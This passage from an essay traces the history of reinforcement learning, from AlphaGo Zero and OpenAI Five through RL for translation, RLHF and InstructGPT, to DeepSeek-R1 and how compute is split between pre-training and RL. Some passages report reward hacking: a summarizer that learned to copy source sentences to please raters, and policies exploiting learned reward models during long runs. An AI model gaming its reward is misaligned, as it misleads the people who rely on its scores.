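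One of Jang's mistakes shows a limit of working with fixed data. Early on, Jang collected games from an expert policy and used them to look for scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a network's performance and its size or amount of training. The problem was purely supervised, so there was no feedback loop to confuse the results, and the curves looked plausible. But the code that used MCTS to label positions had bugs, so the curves may have shown how networks learn from bad labels. Jang concluded that scaling measurements are worth making only once the whole system works.

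The error would have been hard to find from the loss curves, because a larger network can fit wrong labels better than a smaller one, and its loss still falls in the usual way. Freezing the data removes the interaction between the parts, but any fault in the process that produced the data remains. When the labels come from search, that process includes the loop the engineer was trying to set aside.

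### StarCraft and Dota 2

Board games are unusually convenient because a program can simulate them exactly. Exact search is much harder in complex video games. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to imitate human games of the strategy game StarCraft II before it began RL, while OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 by self-play from the beginning.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five was trained. A game lasts about 45 minutes and requires some 20,000 decisions, each among at least 8,000 possible actions. The program used PPO, with no search and no human games to imitate. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

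OpenAI Five is a stronger counterexample than AlphaZero to the idea that RL has to follow imitation, because it did not have search to produce its labels. It still relied on human knowledge of the game, largely through its reward and hand-written rules. The team used its familiarity with the game to write a reward that gave credit for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and it reports that this extra credit was important for success. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy, and the program played only 17 of the game's 117 characters. AlphaStar instead learned how people play from demonstrations, and used statistics from human games for decisions such as what to build and when.

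OpenAI Five, which didn't use search, was much more sensitive to old data than AlphaGo Zero. In small-scale tests, training slowed significantly when the data came from a policy about eight versions old, or roughly 256 updates. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent. AlphaGo Zero trained on its most recent 500,000 games. In the three-day run, the oldest of those games came from about 70,000 updates earlier, and learning was still smooth.

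The two programs differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the labels explain much of the gap. Search identifies a good move in a position, and that move remains good when the network changes. A policy gradient depends on whether a move did better than expected under the policy at the time, and this soon goes out of date. Even search labels eventually become less useful because, as Jang pointed out, a network wastes capacity if it learns the best moves for positions it would no longer reach. The instability that practitioners attribute to RL in general is therefore partly a feature of the policy gradient, which language models also use.

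OpenAI Five also provides evidence about when to settle a system's design. Its developers changed the network, the reward or the game version about every two weeks, and used a technique they called surgery to carry over the learned skills. Afterwards they trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. With the design settled, training took about a fifth of the computation, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original. But Berner and colleagues stress that they could not have started with Rerun, because they arrived at the final design through the lessons of the first RL run.

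Imitation followed by RL is a common way to build strong systems, but not the only one. *The Paradigm*, by James Betker (who writes as jbetker), makes the most common generalization about these histories, that the breakthroughs all began with large-scale data gathering and then used RL. It lists AlphaGo, AlphaStar, AlphaFold, VPT, OpenAI Five and ChatGPT as examples. AlphaGo, AlphaStar, ChatGPT and VPT (an OpenAI program that learned to play Minecraft from videos) fit this pattern. The other two do not, because OpenAI Five gathered its data by playing and, as Betker concedes in a footnote, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not technically use RL. The list also leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which don't fit the pattern either.

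### How far the comparison with language goes

The order of DeepMind's work resembles the history of language models. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, says that programs learned Go from game databases in AlphaGo and later from self-play in AlphaGo Zero. Between the two, AlphaGo Lee's value network trained on games played by AlphaGo itself, and DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, which Silver and colleagues call an initial step towards learning from nothing. Master then used nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's method but still began with human games. The team thus removed the human data from a system that already worked, as Jang later advised others to do. This supports the claim that researchers make progress by starting from a working system, but one project can't show that going straight to self-play would have failed.

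The comparison is weaker as an argument about the training stages of a single model. AlphaZero shows that a supervised stage was unnecessary in three board games, but those games have properties that most language tasks lack. The rules are exact, so a program can simulate any move at no risk. Every finished game has a clear result. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the task stays at the right difficulty. Two untrained language models that compete to write a proof will both fail, and comparing their attempts will teach them almost nothing about proofs.

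The same kind of search is also difficult to use on text. MCTS produces good labels because it visits promising moves many times and counts the visits. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang observed that a language model reasoning in several steps would probably never sample the same step twice, so the counts would mean little. It is also hard to estimate from a half-finished argument whether the conclusion will be right. A search that relied on the model's own probabilities might favour steps that are obvious and correct but don't lead to a solution. Jang does not rule out search returning in some other form, and thinks it may suit mathematics better than, for example, business negotiation. Without an equivalent, language models lack the main thing that kept AlphaGo Zero's training stable from the start.

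Even with better search, a language model could not learn English through self-play alone, because the words of English do not follow from rules the way good moves in a game do. AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings because they are good moves under the rules, and any strong player may find them. AlphaGo Zero likewise found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and then came to prefer new ones. It predicted human moves less accurately than the network trained on them, but this didn't matter because the aim was to win. No amount of self-play could teach a network that English speakers call the Moon "the Moon", or when Neil Armstrong stepped onto it. A language model has to get such facts from people, so some learning from human text is necessary whatever the algorithm. It doesn't follow that the model has to finish learning from the text before any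 RL begins.

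## What delayed large-scale reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers began using RL on language before they had large, stable models. A month after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, researchers at Facebook published a way to use RL to train networks that generate text. Other groups soon used RL for translation, and by 2019 OpenAI was using it on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. But RL remained a short final step for years, and it started to become a major part of training only in 2024.

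### Translation and summaries scored by formula

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues trained recurrent networks to write headlines, translate German talks and caption photographs. Recurrent networks were the usual design for text before transformers. In supervised training, the networks never practised continuing from their own mistakes, and the loss scored each word separately, although users judge whole sentences. With reinforcement learning, a network could instead write a whole sentence and receive that sentence's score as the reward. For translations and captions, the score was BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a text shares with a human version. For headlines, it was ROUGE, a similar measure.

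RL from random weights never converged in a reasonable time, because randomly generated sentences had little chance of success. After supervised training, the model was effectively choosing each word from about 50 options instead of about 10,000. The Facebook team therefore began with supervised training. They then applied RL to only the last two or three words of each sentence, next to twice as many, and so on until it covered the whole sentence.

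This method, called MIXER, beat supervised training on all three tasks. The table also includes DAD, an older method that doesn't use a reward. In DAD, the network sometimes continues from its own words but still trains to predict the reference text.

| Task and metric | Supervised | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
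| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

In translation, DAD improved the score by 2.4 points and MIXER by 3.0, so most of MIXER's gain may have come from training on the network's own output rather than from the reward. The gains also depended on the metric. A headline-generation model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the supervised version's 8.2.

A year later, Google tried RL on a much larger translation system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes supervised training until the model converged, followed by an optional RL stage with a reward similar to BLEU. To keep the RL stage stable, the engineers left a small amount of the supervised loss in the objective. English-to-French translation improved from 38.95 to 39.92 BLEU, while English-to-German fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

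The engineers then combined eight French models and asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. RL had raised the combined system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. With so few sentences and such a small gain in BLEU, the raters could have missed a slight improvement. Still, the result made the engineers doubt that RL was improving anything except BLEU, and they left it out of their experiments on Google's own, far larger datasets. Part of the gain was also easier to get without RL. Adjusting two settings in the program that searches for the best translation added 1.1 BLEU points to a supervised model, but only 0.2 to a model already trained with RL.

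Google had to guard against instability, but it dropped RL because it doubted the reward. Other researchers put more weight on instability. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) write in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that instability makes RL training challenging, especially with deep models and large datasets. Their account is evidence from the time for the explanation in Turck's chapter title. Yet by comparing baselines, reward designs and other settings, they got RL to work well enough to set a record on a Chinese-to-English benchmark.

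Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic doubt in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, about whether the gains from reinforcement learning came from the reward at all. They took a trained German-to-English model and continued its training with BLEU as the reward, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

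With a constant reward and no baseline, a policy gradient reinforces whatever the model samples, which is mostly outputs that were already probable. This concentrates probability on those outputs, which can raise BLEU without teaching the model anything about translation. In an experiment with a baseline that made the average reward zero, the model no longer learned at all, although in theory the baseline should have helped.

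Choshen and colleagues also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from a real translation model's probabilities and using a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one. Even at that rate, RL made the right token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In about half the cases where the real model's first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower, so RL could correct little beyond near misses. This weakness is why a small gain in BLEU was poor evidence that a model had learned from its reward. It may not extend to all policy gradients, since the translation experiment drew one sample at a time, whereas GRPO compares a group of samples.

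### Rewards from human preferences

Because reward formulas were unreliable, OpenAI used human judgments to learn the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the 2019 project with the sign error, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to make the model's story continuations more cheerful or more vivid, and raters preferred them to the original model's at least 86% of the time. For summaries, the team applied RL directly to the pre-trained model without any SFT on example summaries, so skipping SFT was already possible in 2019.

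Those summaries also showed how a learned reward can mislead. Raters preferred them to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a rater in a hurry can check them easily. Simply taking the first three sentences of the source did slightly better with raters than the model did. When the team ran SFT before RL, the model copied much less, but it made more factual errors and raters liked its summaries less.

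In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked more closely with the raters and collected their comparisons in large batches. They first trained their models with SFT on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then with RLHF using PPO. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. However, the team did not have the resources to put the same human effort into better example summaries, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from RL and how much from careful human data.

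The reward model limited how far this training could go. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the summaries at first improved and then got worse, until people tended to prefer summaries with lower predicted rewards. Training could also be unstable, so they gave PPO's value function its own network. Sharing one with the policy could damage the pre-trained policy early in training.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything users asked of GPT-3. The result was InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the human data for three steps:

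1. The contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 trained on them by SFT. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. These rankings trained the reward model.

3. PPO trained the SFT model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

SFT also helped OpenAI collect training prompts, a purpose separate from stabilizing RL. People seldom gave plain GPT-3 the kind of instructions that OpenAI wanted to train on. OpenAI therefore asked contractors to write the first prompts, trained early models by SFT alone and put them online. Users' prompts to those models then supplied most of the data for InstructGPT.

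The difference between GPT-3's and InstructGPT's answers to the moon-landing request reflects both imitation and RL, but Ouyang and colleagues also tested each stage. Raters liked the RL model's answers best, followed by those of the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and GPT-3 without one. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

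RL also cost the model some ability, with lower scores on tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To limit the loss, the team added pre-training text to the RL objective:

objective = average of [reward − β ln(π/π_SFT)] over the model's answers + γ × average of ln π over pre-training text

InstructGPT's RL objective had two parts, the usual reward with a KL penalty and a term for next-token prediction on pre-training data, weighted by γ. Adding the second part greatly reduced the drop in benchmark performance caused by RL, without making raters like the answers less. The standard version of InstructGPT therefore continued a little pre-training during RL, so the two stages were already less separate in 2022 than they are usually described.

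The team also had trouble with stability, but in a supervised component, the reward model. Training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for PPO's value function. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead, which also saved computing power.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI credited large-scale RL for this ability but did not publish the training procedure. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and described its training in much more detail. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published that September, gives the fullest account.

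DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, with no SFT. The developers suspected that human examples of reasoning might keep the model from finding better methods. They prompted the model only to give some reasoning and then an answer, with markers around each. Half of the reward was for a verifiably correct result and half was for using the markers properly. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because it had found that policies exploit such models during long RL runs.

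On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though nobody had shown it examples of this. Part of the gain depended on allowing longer answers. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, after about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps.

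R1-Zero was less useful as a product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general questions because its training had covered only problems with checkable answers. For R1, DeepSeek therefore restored a small supervised stage, first training the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The model then went through RL on reasoning, a second supervised stage that included writing and other general tasks, and a final RL stage for both reasoning and human preferences.

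The table gives the scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and AlpacaEval estimates how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
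| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The first SFT stage accounts for most of R1's advantage over R1-Zero in following instructions, but it did much less for reasoning. The final R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and much lower on CNMO. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because R1-Zero trained with a higher length limit than R1 had in its first RL stage. But it does show that SFT was unnecessary for strong mathematical reasoning, at least with this base model. SFT made the reasoning readable and the model useful for other work. To improve readability, DeepSeek also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance in its tests.

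### Instability and its rivals

Instability was a problem throughout this history. Google mixed in supervised loss, Stiennon and colleagues separated PPO's networks, and Guo and colleagues still warn that too loose a clipping limit may destabilize training. But a comparison within R1's own training suggests that the reward limited reinforcement learning more than instability did. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on problems whose answers a program could check. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to its starting point. In R1's final RL stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek used the same basic algorithm in both cases, and could run it about 26 times as long when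 it trusted the reward.

Some of the apparent instability in RL therefore came from rewards that stopped being reliable measures of quality when models were heavily optimized against them. This fits the earlier analysis of graders, in which the feedback loop amplifies whatever the grader scores highly. Instability and the lack of good rewards are thus overlapping explanations for the delay.

In an August 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy called the reward model in RLHF "just a vibe check" because it predicts what raters tend to like instead of whether the answer solves the problem. He wrote that RLHF could not run for long because the model soon learns to game its reward. Go has an objective result, but it is hard to define one for summarizing an article, telling a joke or answering a vague question about a software installation. Karpathy concluded that nobody had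 yet convincingly demonstrated true RL on a language model at scale in an open domain.

OpenAI released o1 about five weeks later, but R1 suggests that Karpathy was largely right about open tasks. DeepSeek's long RL runs for R1 were on mathematics, programming and logic. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-annotated SFT data and only a few hundred steps of RL. Guo and colleagues describe larger-scale RL on such tasks as an open problem.

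John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the inventor of PPO, gave a similar account on the podcast TalkRL. In standard RL benchmarks, researchers usually write the reward into the code, but in real use someone has to decide whether the system did well. Schulman worried less about random disagreement among raters than about consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers. He added that a team with a reward model can skip RL by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This gave developers a simpler way to use human ratings and one less reason to build a large RL system.

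In mathematics and programming, however, reinforcement learning had to wait for a model that sometimes got the answers right. Trustworthy rewards were already available, since answer keys and unit tests are older than language models and anyone could have used them as rewards in 2015. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. At that rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer, compared with 1.6% at a success rate of 0.1%.

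Schulman's recollections support this explanation. OpenAI's early World of Bits project tried to train agents to use web browsers, much as Universe did. Schulman said it was "way too early", and OpenAI abandoned the idea for several years. OpenAI returned to it in 2021 with WebGPT because language models had become good enough. WebGPT searched the web and wrote answers with citations. It read the text of web pages, whereas World of Bits had worked from raw images of the screen, so the input had changed as well as the models. Like InstructGPT, WebGPT learned from human demonstrations before RL.

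The weakness of early models explains only part of the delay, because a weak model can be trained on easier problems. GPT-2 was good enough for RL to change the tone of its stories, and a model that fails at competition mathematics may still solve some school exercises. But RL on easy exercises would have produced a less impressive result than R1, so teams had less reason to pay for it.

Earlier researchers would also have needed systems that could generate enough text. R1-Zero produced 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million over its training run. At an average of only 1,000 tokens per answer, that would have been 5.3 billion tokens. OpenAI's 2019 summarization runs used two million summaries of at most 75 tokens each, or no more than 150 million tokens, from a far smaller model. vLLM, one of the programs that now make such sampling fast, dates from 2023.

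After a model generates text, a program also has to check it, which can be slow. Guo and colleagues report that R1 improved little on software-engineering tasks because evaluations took so long that they had not used large-scale RL extensively there. They had a strong base model and a usable reward, but slow evaluation still held them back. This is good evidence that infrastructure alone can delay RL, but weaker evidence about the years before 2022, when few teams had a good reason to build such infrastructure.

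The last rival explanation is that developers got more from other improvements. At Google, splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words raised English-to-French translation by 1.05 BLEU, slightly more than RL did. Schulman moved from RL benchmarks to language models after being "blown away" by GPT-3, which had only been pre-trained. RLHF did help a small InstructGPT model beat one more than a hundred times its size, but that comparison measured how well the answers suited users. On some tests of ability RL made the model worse, so a laboratory that wanted a more capable model in 2022 had good reason to spend its money on pre-training. This evidence is mostly indirect, because the explanation is about what laboratories chose to fund and these results show only what they stood to gain.

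The explanations apply to different parts of the delay. Poor rewards best explain why RL played a small role in translation and why RLHF runs were short, and they still limited R1 on open tasks. In mathematics and programming, where good rewards had long existed, weak base models best explain the delay before GPT-3. As models improved after that, slow sampling and the returns from pre-training probably mattered more. Instability made all of this work harder and helps explain why teams started from supervised models, but they used RL anyway, and only its large-scale use on tasks with checkable answers came late.

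## Why teams settle the model before they scale reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between a better base model and more RL. Until 2024 developers put nearly all of it into the base model, partly because they could choose a base model through experiments that used little computing power, while RL methods were much harder to compare that way.

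### What a comparison costs

Suppose a team wants to know which of two architectures will do better in a pre-training run of 1,000 units of compute. It trains small versions of each on the same text, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. With a sound recipe, the loss follows a simple scaling law over a wide range:

loss = floor + k × C^(−b)

where C is the compute, and the team fits the floor, k and b to its small runs. The four runs cost 15 units for each architecture, or 1.5% of the large run, and the fitted curves indicate which design should be ahead at 1,000 units. The forecast is only as good as the data, as Jang's wrongly labelled Go positions showed.

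In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei expresses the value of a better design as a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 gives the results of a $10 million run for $5 million. He writes that companies often find multipliers of about 1.2 and only occasionally find one of about 10. Even a multiplier of 1.2 saves about $17 million on a $100 million run, so it is worth looking for one before the run starts.

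In RL, a model trains on text it generates itself, so two designs can't share a fixed body of text. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) normally used 768 answers of up to 14,336 tokens for each update, or as many as 11 million new tokens. To measure progress, they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems every 100 updates. They limited their first comparisons to 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, partly because some variants became unstable beyond that point. When they trained the same recipe three times, the estimated final pass rate varied by about 0.02 either way, so an improvement of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from the variation between runs.

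The right RL plan also depends on the model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the RL budget into generating rollouts, updating the policy and scoring the results. A larger model needs more computation per token, so the same budget covers fewer rollouts or updates, about half as many if the computation per token doubles. A team can't decide how to divide the budget until it knows the model's size, but this dependence is also a reason to choose the model and the RL plan together.

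### What survives a new base model

RL settings that suit one base model may not suit the next. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, states that the theory of RL is less developed than that of pre-training. The team therefore had to run each stage several times to find the best settings for its base model. Post-training took about nine days. If each new base model needs a fresh search, some of the effort spent on the old one is wasted.

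DeepSeek's experience suggests that the waste can be small. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and a different attention mechanism from its predecessors, yet DeepSeek kept its GRPO settings close to those it had used before. The old settings were good enough to keep, though they may not have been the best ones for V4.

The gains from RL can also pass to another model as training data. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used RL to train specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. Models trained on this data did only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL removed the difference. For V4, DeepSeek used more than ten specialists and a method called on-policy distillation. The final model generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities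 for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. Distillation replaced the stage in which V3.2 learned from several kinds of reward at once.

These results are encouraging for a team that wants to start RL early, but the experiment did not test moving skills to a new architecture, because the V3.2 specialists and the final model came from the same base checkpoint.

The specialists all start from the same base model, so it deserves more careful testing than any single RL run. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and each of six RL runs takes 2. A failed RL run wastes 2 units, while a serious flaw in the base model that appears only after all six runs could waste all 112. But if only RL can reveal the flaw, trying one run before starting the other five uses the least compute to find it.

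### Waiting for a better method

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Patel asked why laboratories spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model and only about a million on RL. Sholto Douglas, who was working on scaling RL at Anthropic, compared the decision to space travel, where a crew that waits for a faster ship can arrive before one that leaves immediately. He said a laboratory similarly wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits a lot of compute to a run.

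The prospect of a better RL algorithm is a sensible reason to postpone the largest run, but not to postpone RL research, because a better algorithm will arrive only if someone keeps running RL experiments. This reason concerns the RL method rather than the architecture, so it doesn't directly support finishing the model first.

Douglas also said that RL can add abilities to a base model step by step, whereas a mistake halfway through pre-training can ruin the run. OpenAI increased its compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, which Douglas took as a sign that it had tried one level of compute, seen that it worked and then used more. If Douglas is right, caution matters more in pre-training than in RL, where mistakes do less damage because a team can stop the training, inspect the results and extend it.

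A team that has stabilized pre-training and moved on to RL may have to return to the problem when it changes the architecture. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes that model's pre-training as remarkably stable, but DeepSeek-V4's loss spiked repeatedly, and going back to a checkpoint helped only for a while. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. They capped some of these values and, after a spike, temporarily used slightly older weights to choose the experts.

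Patel's figure of a million dollars came from Amodei, who wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players" and that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were by then racing to increase it to hundreds of millions or billions. These are round, unaudited numbers from an essay about export controls. If a million dollars was enough for huge gains, the cost of the final run can't have kept large laboratories from trying RL sooner. Amodei's own explanation was that this type of RL was new.

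### The share that goes to RL

DeepSeek reported using 2,664,000 GPU-hours to pre-train V3, another 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. Training R1-Zero from the same base model took about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

| Model | What the figure covers | Share of pre-training compute | Basis |
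|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | SFT and RL | 0.2% | calculated from disclosed GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | RL | 3.75% | calculated by Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | post-training | over 10% | stated by DeepSeek |

If V3.2's pre-training took about as many GPU-hours as V3's, then post-training, at 10% or more of that total, would have taken at least 266,000 GPU-hours, though this is only an estimate. DeepSeek gives the 10% figure once for all post-training and once for RL alone, which suggests that RL accounted for most of the post-training compute.

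The rise from 0.2% to over 10% is somewhat exaggerated because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the R1 series during post-training, and the 5,000 GPU-hours don't appear to include the compute used to train those models. The table also covers only one company. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, but we can't tell from these multiples what share of total compute went to RL.

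Research takes compute on top of these shares. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their study, including 100,000 for the largest run. *Olmo 3* reports that testing checkpoints takes a larger proportion of compute during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

### Forecasting an RL run

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted to make RL as predictable as pre-training. They used this curve for the pass rate on held-out problems after an amount of compute C:

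pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling, the rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, two methods both start at 0.30, with B equal to 1.

| GPU-hours | Method 1: ceiling 0.60, C_mid 4,000 | Method 2: ceiling 0.70, C_mid 10,000 |
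|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

A team that stopped at 8,000 GPU-hours and compared the scores would choose the first method, but fitting the curves would show that the second should overtake it at 14,000. In the real experiments, allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also slowed early progress but led to better results later, as did using larger batches.

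For a model with eight billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the run's progress up to 100,000. For Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of the fits because including them made the fits less reliable.

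The experiments also showed that some choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast a run approached it. The loss function and numerical precision both affected the ceiling, and calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit format raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. How the loss was averaged and the rewards were scaled mostly affected speed. A system in which the sampler keeps writing while the trainer updates the model was much faster than one that works in separate batches, but reached about the same ceiling.

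Settings don't divide strictly into those that raise the ceiling and those that affect speed. Khatri and colleagues put the choice of training problems among the things that affect speed, yet their run reached a higher ceiling when they dropped problems the model had already mastered. They also combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The 32-bit calculation, which was so important in the first experiment, hardly mattered for the smaller model under ScaleRL, although it still helped Scout. So a setting can raise the ceiling in one recipe and do little in another.

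### Later tests of the curve

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the forecasts on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and average scores but much less reliable for coding and planning, including in a run trained partly on coding problems. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is an easier test.

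The ceiling is the most doubtful part. Cheng and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to approach it.

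So later work supports forecasting results to about twice the compute, on the kind of task used for training. That is useful, but the range is much shorter than in the pre-training example, where runs of up to 8 units of compute predicted the result at 1,000.

### Whether it still pays to wait

Even short-range forecasts weaken the case for waiting to scale reinforcement learning. Douglas's reason for waiting was uncertainty about the algorithm, but a team can now compare algorithms in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours before it commits 100,000. It can also stop a disappointing run halfway with some confidence that the results would not have improved enough in the second half.

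However, the curve describes one model trained on one set of data, so it doesn't predict what RL would do for a different base model, which is what a team needs to know when choosing an architecture. The choice of base model can also matter more than the RL settings. Scout surpassed the eight-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, though this excludes the compute used to pre-train either model.

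Shen and colleagues tried to predict the effect of RL from pre-training. They used chess because such experiments are very expensive with language. They pre-trained models of various sizes on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used RL on puzzles with one correct solution. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, the pre-training loss predicted well the puzzle score a model would reach with a given amount of RL. Checkpoints with more pre-training also improved faster under RL. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

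This finding is the best support for settling the base model first, since it means that a team can learn a lot about the final result by measuring loss, which takes little compute. But all the chess models used the same basic architecture, so the experiment shows that loss can rank checkpoints and sizes within one design, not that it would correctly rank two different designs.

Shen and colleagues also worked out the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% with a small budget to 32% with a large one. With little compute, starting RL earlier did not make up for the weaker model. As the budget grew, extra pre-training helped less and RL became the better use of compute. DeepSeek also shifted compute toward RL, though the percentages for chess can't be carried over to language models.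 The best split also depends on the goal, and for pass@16, more pre-training was often the better choice.

RL's share of training compute need not keep growing as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates the best way to divide compute among training stages for a highly simplified network. Pre-training receives the largest share, while RL's share first rises with the total budget and then falls.

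### Designing the architecture for RL

An architecture with a low pre-training loss may still generate answers slowly, because the loss doesn't measure that speed. Suppose design X reaches the same loss as design Y with 95 units of pre-training compute instead of 100, but needs twice as much compute to generate a rollout.

| Rollout cost with design Y | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 97 | 101 |
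| 10 units | 115 | 110 |

Architecture X is cheaper when RL is a small final step, but architecture Y is cheaper once rollouts cost a tenth as much as pre-training. A design that was right in 2024 could therefore have been wrong by the end of 2025 simply because developers were doing more RL.

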